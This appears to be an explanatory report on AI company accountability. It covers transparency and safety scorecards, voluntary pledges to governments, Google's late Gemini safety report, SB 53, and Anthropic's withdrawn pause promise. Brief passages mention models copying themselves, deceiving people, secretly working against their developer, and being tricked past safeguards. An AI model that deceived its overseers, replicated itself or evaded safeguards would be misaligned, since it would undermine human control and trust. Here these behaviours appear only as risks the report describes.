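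The companies may also have tuned their products to the test. They knew that Buolamwini and Gebru had used politicians' official portraits, and could have trained their software on similar photographs. These portraits are well lit and show people facing the camera, so a better score on them doesn't guarantee a better result on a blurred picture from a shop's security camera.

After American safety inspectors publicised one dangerous workplace in local newspapers, others nearby improved too. Amazon and Kairos could read about *Gender Shades* just as easily, but they do not seem to have fixed the fault it found in other companies' products. One likely reason is that they did not face inspections. Seven months was also a short time to learn from criticism of other companies.

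### Amazon's reply and the limits on police use

Amazon disputed the results in January 2019. Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud computing business, objected that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the feature that guesses a person's gender. Police forces used a different feature, which compares faces. He also said that they had used an outdated version, and that Amazon's own tests of the current one had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

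His first point matters, because a false match is more likely to lead to a wrongful arrest than a wrong guess about gender is. But outsiders could not check Amazon's tests as Amazon could check theirs. That spring more than two dozen AI researchers signed a letter defending the study and asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police, but the sales continued.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all restricted their face-recognition businesses in June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the United States. IBM announced that it would leave the general face-recognition business. Amazon barred police from using its face-matching feature for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until Congress passed a law. All three acted within a few days, more than two years after *Gender Shades*, so the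 protests were probably the immediate cause. The audits had given the protesters' allies in Congress and in civil liberties groups specific findings to cite.

The limits have lasted, with exceptions. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and the ban was still in its terms of service in 2024, although police could use the feature to look for missing people. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded, since in 2023 the company won a British government contract to build a biometrics system that includes face matching.

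### Three editions of a transparency score

Buolamwini and her colleagues scored what products did, but the best-known scores of whole AI companies rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. University researchers started *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to encourage developers to share more information about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it discloses what it pays the people who prepare its data, and give one point for each yes. Ten companies averaged 37 points in the first edition, published that October.

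*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same questions, but the researchers no longer searched for the answers themselves. They asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58. All eight developers that were also in the first edition improved, by 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one point.

Some of the rise came from the new method, since a company knows more about itself than a researcher can find online. But the companies also released information they had never published before, on 16.6 of the questions on average. The researchers wanted companies to disclose more, and the companies did so when asked. Some of these disclosures took little effort, however, as when several companies gained points by explaining that they had not paid anybody to create training data.

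In 2025 the average fell to 40.69. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores of all six companies assessed in every edition fell that year. Some scores in this table are calculated from the changes the researchers reported.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
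| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

### How much of the fall was real

Most of the 17-point drop came from a change in which companies were scored. Four of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index were new (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged 21.5. The other nine had also been scored in 2024, and their average fell by six points, from about 55 to 49. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, rose from 56 to 72, while the other seven fell by nearly 15 points on average. The French company Mistral fell furthest, from 55 to 18.

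The test had also become harder. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Fewer companies also cooperated. Of the 23 the researchers approached, seven sent in reports, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it was not really an AI developer. Wan and colleagues wrote reports themselves for six important companies that had not sent one, and these scored about half as high as the companies' own reports. Companies that write their own reports can reveal things no outsider could find, and they also seem to be more open in general. On six questions that depend entirely on public material, they averaged 4.6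 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

The clearest evidence of growing secrecy comes from comparing a company's answers to the same question in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI named the supplier of its computers in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still said which type of chip it had used, but not how many. Some companies therefore withdrew information, but these examples are too few to show how much of the fall that explains.

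Wan and colleagues connect these withdrawals with AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about their training data, and many treat their computing power as a trade secret. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same statement that the information was proprietary. IBM had a commercial reason to disclose more, because its business customers take on some of the risk of a model and want to know what went into it. It disclosed that one of its models had cost about $10 million to build. Almost all its answers also followed the format of the sample answers the researchers sent out, which suggests that a high score depends a good deal on careful form-filling.

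The five big companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. If so, public scoring can push companies to meet a minimum without giving them a reason to go far beyond it.

It is hard to establish whether the scoring itself changed anything. Bommasani and colleagues think it probably contributed to the rise in 2024, but they acknowledge that companies seldom explain why they change. They cite an earlier study of a digital rights ranking, in which a researcher interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced the companies. The 2025 edition of the index contains one fairly direct sign of influence. AI companies had promised the White House that they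 would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they do this, and Wan and colleagues report that some published the information because of the index. The researchers checked that the descriptions existed but did not test the protections.

### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies since November 2024. Its stated aim is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies.

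The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

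The table gives each company's overall grade in this edition and the previous one, along with its grades in two of the six areas. On the institute's scale, a C is worth 2.0 and a D is worth 1.0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
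| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | C− | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

OpenAI's fall from a C+ means little, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and a slightly more generous mark or two would have kept it there. The reviewers criticised OpenAI, for example because its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, but they also judged it the best of the nine companies at risk assessment.

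The reviewers had more serious complaints about xAI. It had published no results on whether its model could do AI research, an ability that could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. It also had no procedure linking the results of its safety tests to decisions about release. The reviewers cited the sexual images that people had made with its chatbot Grok, some of which showed minors. DeepSeek and Z.ai had published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblower policy.

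The two editions aren't exactly comparable, because for the summer edition the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. The results were similar overall, and no company scored above C+ in either edition. The reviewers also found that four leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause development.

### Whether Meta had changed

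Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is weak evidence that public grading worked, because the two companies it overtook had both done worse than before. Meta's previous grade was a D, which requires a score of at least 1.0, and Z.ai, now in fifth place, scored 0.88. Meta would therefore have come fourth even if its own score had not changed. Its new score of 1.32 is just above the 1.3 needed for a D+.

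Much of the limited improvement came from a longer safety framework that Meta published in April 2026. It sorts models into three levels of risk and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The reviewers praised its account of how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and gave Meta a C− for safety frameworks, its best grade in any area. They also found large gaps. Meta disclosed no test thresholds for chemical and biological risks, and the framework gives the company's board no power over decisions to release a model.

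Some of the evidence concerns conduct. The reviewers credited Meta with running more safety tests, both internally and with outsiders, although it had not tested whether its models could manipulate people. Meta also offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. This is a form of concealment that makes Meta's account of its own safety work harder to check.

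Meta also scored poorly on current harms, the area where the institute relied least on company policies. This area covers serious incidents and safety tests that outside researchers run on the models. Meta received a D−, below the C− given to both Z.ai and Alibaba, neither of which had published a framework. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because a company with billions of users will have more incidents for journalists to report, and the reviewers took account of a $375 million jury finding over children's safety on its platforms. Still, it suggests that Meta's rise reflects better documentation and somewhat more testing, with no sign yet that its products harm fewer people.

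It is also unclear whether the grades prompted companies to publish their frameworks. A new California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and European regulators were due to gain the power to fine companies in August 2026. The institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as these deadlines approached. Legal requirements may have influenced Meta's new framework more than its grade did. A better test of the framework will be whether Meta ever delays or changes a model because of it.

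### Scoring what companies publish

Like Responsible Care's auditors, people who grade AI companies mostly check policies and systems rather than results. They also have less access than those auditors, because most of them never visit the companies. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also admits that it struggles to distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but discloses little.

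Scores can therefore be too low for a careful but secretive company and too high for a careless one with a good policy team. A rising score is also weak evidence that a company has changed what it does, since hiring somebody to write up existing practice costs much less than changing it.

Disclosing risks can also hurt a company. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index had published tests of what their models could do, which helps promote the models. Only four had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits. If a developer runs ten safety tests and admits to failing three, journalists can report the failures and lawyers can use them as evidence. A developer that runs no tests avoids this. Awarding points for disclosure offsets this disadvantage a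 little, which is the best argument for scoring companies on what they publish. Critics can also hold a company to a threshold it has published.

Tests that outsiders run on a product, such as those in *Gender Shades*, avoid part of the problem. A researcher can ask a chatbot dangerous questions and count the bad answers, but this won't show whether the company protects its model from theft or whether its managers listen to safety staff. Checking those things requires access to the company's internal workings. The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests, and that companies had paid some of the outsiders who tested their models before release.

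### Mistral's objection and the unanswered surveys

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the scoring method penalises open-source efforts such as its own (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral releases model weights for anyone to download, so the businesses that use its models choose how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. It also said that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on those companies.

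The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from training the safeguards out of its model. A company that gives away its weights has little control over that, and the institute won't see any safeguards that Mistral's customers add. But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. Mistral had published neither, even though it had signed a commitment in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored higher. Mistral also has closed models, including the one on which Wan and colleagues scored it in 2025.

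The Future of Life Institute did its own research and also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their arrangements for whistleblowers and outside testing. This gave each company a chance to make its case directly, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply. In eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times".

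A company that ignores the survey loses marks in two ways: it misses the chance to supply unpublished evidence, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed a statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Neither indicator measures how safely a company builds its models. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. A company that disagrees with them could reasonably expect low marks for its opinions as well as its conduct, although that wouldn't explain Mistral's poor results on the outside safety tests.

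Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that their participation showed they cared. Nobody outside the companies can check the claim about internal discussions. Five of the nine companies being graded answered the survey in summer 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five also answered the previous one. The institute was grading eight companies at that time, and xAI was still replying.

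## What AI companies promised governments in 2023 and 2024

The graders in the previous section measured AI companies against standards that outsiders chose. Researchers can also compare the companies' promises to governments with what the companies did afterward.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024. The first seven applied the commitments only to new models more powerful than any already released. They said they intended to follow the commitments until laws covering the same issues came into force.

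In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on these promises. The table lists each promise in plain words with the companies' average score.

| Promise | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Test models for dangers before release, using staff and outside experts | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
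| Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and the results of safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about it | 35% |

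### How a promise became a score

Wang and colleagues used the White House's wording to split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was just above half. The paper published by AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, gives the average as 53.3 per cent in the results and 54 per cent in the abstract, while the abstract on the conference's website gives 52 per cent.

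One of the 30 indicators was based on the promise to limit access to model weights to staff who need them for their work. To earn the point, a company had to say publicly that it restricted access to the weights themselves. A general statement about protecting data or code was not enough. OpenAI scored one because it had described an internal service that controls which employees can access sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic scored zero because it discussed tools for managing access in its safety policy but did not say that they covered the weights. Adding a sentence that said so could have raised Anthropic's total from 24 to 25, the same as OpenAI's.

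Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of many promises. For example, the White House had asked companies to "protect children" without saying from what or how.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17 per cent, although the same paper gives 23 per cent elsewhere. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The detailed tables in the paper's full version give it all three points for this promise because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. Counting it as zero lowers the average to 17 per cent.

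A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. They ignored leaks and news reports, partly because they thought it fairer to let each company control its own score. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

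The method could also score companies too highly. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption stops it from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content is inflated too, because eight companies made no models that produce sound or images and received full marks by default. Without those 32 points, the overall average would fall to 50 per cent. The study therefore measures how much evidence companies published, not what share of their promises they kept.

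### Whether the White House pledge changed anything

Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored them only once, so they could not compare the scores with earlier ones or with those of companies that did not sign, such as xAI and Mistral. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study, had raised the same problem a year after the first companies signed. He said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) that it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway.

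In March 2023, four months before it signed the commitments, OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4 that described tests by outside experts. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent in the study by Wang and colleagues, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so the first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, meaning that the first group's way of doing business already fitted the promises better.

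Commercial interest also explains some of the scores. As in the transparency index, companies readily published information that helped sell their products, and all 16 had described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share unpublished safety information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. These agreements were a change in conduct, since neither company had one when it signed the pledge. But the institute didn't exist then either, so the government's decision to create it mattered at least as much as the companies' promise to share information.

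The commitments may also have led Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to found the Frontier Model Forum soon after signing. Bommasani told MIT Technology Review that joining a body the companies funded themselves might not be in the spirit of the commitments, but could let competitors warn each other about dangers they would otherwise keep quiet about. Outsiders can't see most of what the forum's members tell one another.

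Some companies offered rewards for reporting flaws, as they had promised, but excluded important safety problems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also written a year after the first signing, reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover problems such as ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models altogether. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same promise, so either the company had widened its programme by the end of 2024 or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team interpreted its rules differently.

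Testing had similar gaps. The White House text mentions the risk of a model copying itself, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which it considered a possible first step towards copying themselves. Transformer also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week, and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had tested the model, but it fitted the tests to the release date. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of gap between formal policy and actual work in other organisations.

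### A promise with a deadline

The next large pledge was easier to check because it required a specific document by a set date. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if it failed. In the extreme, it would not develop or release the model at all. Axios reported that leading companies later weakened such promises.

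Three of the 16 companies had already published detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. They were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had released its framework only days before the Seoul summit. When OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments at the Paris summit, it pointed to a framework it had published after the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Seoul promise to publish a framework required little new from these three companies.

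The other 13 make a better test. According to an early list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, seven of them published a framework by about the deadline: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, whose version was a draft. Of the six that had not, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had published nothing similar.

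The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, was stricter. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that six of the 16 companies had met every part of the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among the other ten even though both had published something. Its highest grade was a B−, which Anthropic received, and six companies got an F. It also found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. A framework with a vague threshold is hard to break because nobody can show that a model has crossed the threshold.

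Even so, the Seoul pledge probably caused some companies to publish. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Cohere, G42 and xAI released their frameworks in the ten days or so before the Paris summit opened, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many to publish at once. Some might have published later without the pledge. Magic, a small American company, had written a policy before it signed. It joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to MLex (2025).

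The effect seems to have faded once the deadline passed. By December 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20, and METR counted 12 with published frameworks. The only addition since METR's earlier list was Nvidia. None of the original signatories that missed the deadline had published a framework since, and the companies that had kept their promise had no way to punish them.

### Google's missing safety report

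On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, and let anyone use it for free. It did not publish a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for major new models. It had made similar promises at the Seoul summit and under a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich countries.

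Reporters began asking about the missing report within days. Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day, Gemini's head of product told another news site that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". When *Fortune* published its article on 9 April, Google had still not released a card or answered questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

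*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, describes what happened next. On 16 April, three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Google published further technical reports up to June, but PauseAI says it still did not name the testers or say whether any government was involved.

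In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of a "troubling breach of trust". The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to disclose who its outside testers were and when they tested. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It also said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had examined Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

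Google's defence was stronger than it looked because the promises were loosely written. The White House commitments required a report but set no deadline for it. At Seoul, Google had promised to assess risks before releasing a model, and it said it had done so. PauseAI accused it of breaking only the spirit of that promise. Google had also promised to be open about how it carried out the commitments, but that promise had no deadline either. PauseAI had a stronger case on Google's promise to explain whether governments and other outsiders helped to assess a model's risks. Google had avoided that question in April, and its answer in August still did not say when the institute had tested the model or what the institute had found.

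Public criticism may have led Google to disclose some of this sooner. The 28 April addition addressed a gap that reporters had already asked about, and Google named the British institute in its response to the letter. The model card is weaker evidence, since Google had said on 2 April that it would publish one. All these disclosures came after the public had begun using the model, when a warning about its dangers would have been less useful.

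Other companies were also publishing less at this time. OpenAI released the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool itself, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that this was not a frontier model. Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Nolan and Kahn note that competition had become fiercer and that the new Trump administration wanted lighter regulation. The administration had cancelled an order by President Biden that expanded on the commitments his White House had requested, but the commitments were still in place.

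Google's next big launch was a harder test of whether the criticism had changed its behavior. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and published a model card the same day. In its announcement, it named the UK AI Security Institute and several private companies among those that had tested the model or had early access to it. A separate report on severe risks is dated the same month. This was a clear improvement on the spring, but one launch doesn't show a lasting change. Google also had another reason to publish on time, because European law had applied to new general-purpose models since August.

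### When the promises became law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how a company can meet these duties. Bommasani, who had helped to grade the White House promises, also worked on the code. Signing is voluntary. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

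The code includes much of what the companies had promised at Seoul, such as a safety framework with risk thresholds, tests before release and a role for outside evaluators. It also requires a report on each model by the time the company puts the model on the European market. Companies send the framework and the report to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only in some circumstances. A company can therefore follow the code and still publish little or nothing that researchers can grade. This might explain some of Mistral's low marks, although Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish its framework.

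California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table compares its main rules with the earlier promises.

| Subject | Voluntary promise | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 (Seoul) | Publish one and comply with it |
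| Report on a new model | Publish one, with no date given (White House) | Publish it before or at release |
| Outside testers | Explain their role, if any (Seoul) | State how far they were involved |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly (Seoul) | Publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| If a company fails | No penalty | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Its timing rule prohibits a company in Google's position from publishing the report three weeks after releasing a new frontier model to the public.

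The pledges made a law like California's SB 53 easier to write, because legislators could copy practices that large companies had already accepted and would find it hard to call impossible. Defenders of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, claimed a similar success when American law adopted most of its codes. But SB 53 also kept a weakness of the pledges by letting each company decide where its thresholds lie and what safeguards they trigger. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise framework now carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't.

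The first public dispute over SB 53 was about this kind of wording. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as having "high" ability in cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model itself deceiving people or working against them. The group said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken the law.

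OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when a model was both highly capable in cyberattacks and able to work on its own for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own for that long. OpenAI had written the disputed passage and could revise it, provided it published the change and the reasons for it.

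If OpenAI did break the law, an official finding that it had done so would matter more than the fine. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. As with American workplace inspections, bad publicity could do more harm. The Midas Project can publicise an alleged violation, but only California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court over it.

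## Promises that AI companies later weakened or withdrew

AI companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Its central promise was to stop developing or releasing a model if the model's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic never paused under that policy, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its main competitors have weakened similar pledges, and OpenAI and Google have also retreated from promises about computing power and weapons.

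### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping people make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Each higher level required stricter protection against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than it could add these protections.

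Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to warn early, so that a model would not become dangerous between tests. After a warning, staff had to stop training until security for the next safety level was ready or they had shown that the test was too cautious. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

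Anthropic's board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, and the company had to publish any change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. The one large exception it described was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, in which it might loosen its rules after consulting governments. It did not accept ordinary competition as a reason to loosen them, and wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

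Anthropic drew policymakers' attention to its pause commitment. In its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it welcomed the British government's support for such policies, said it was adopting its own unilaterally, and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic still opened the 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* by calling it a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

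### What the promise achieved

Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025. When it announced the policy's latest revision, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers. These are separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, thinks the company would not have resisted misuse so well without something like it. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership made it harder for them to refuse.

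This is the best evidence that the promise caused a substantive change, although it comes from the company and one of its staff. Some competitors have built similar classifiers. They may have copied Anthropic, or the industry may already have been moving in that direction.

Anthropic had also begun to loosen the policy before it dropped the pause promise. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that the level 3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic made this change shortly before it activated level 3 that month and claimed to meet the standard.

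### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against theft by foreign states, for example, is now only a recommendation, though Anthropic promised to keep the level 3 protections it already had.

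The table shows how its position on careless competitors changed.

| Version | What Anthropic said it would do if competitors lacked safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Keep to its own safeguards, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Possibly lower its safeguards, while admitting the danger |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause |

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay unless it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. The promise therefore doesn't cover a close race in which even one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

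The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high, since the model must be able to replace or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic has twice revised its test for this threshold. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, issued in July 2026, a model does not cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

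Anthropic replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report explaining why it thinks it is justified in continuing. It has kept up both. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, the chance that its models are secretly working against it. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic says it met one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic set that goal itself and was also the judge of whether it had been met.

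In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund worry about this reliance on self-reporting. Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or, since April, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Anthropic has also run voluntary reviews. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in one report but agreed that the risk was low.

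### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky helped METR design policies of this kind in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal stake in the company. He argues that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe, because the firms with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the paused company would lose influence and fall behind in safety research.

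Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic can no longer rule out that its models would substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but even after supporting a long laboratory trial, it can't show that they would. He expects that if Anthropic stopped work on such uncertain evidence, people would think it was raising a false alarm.

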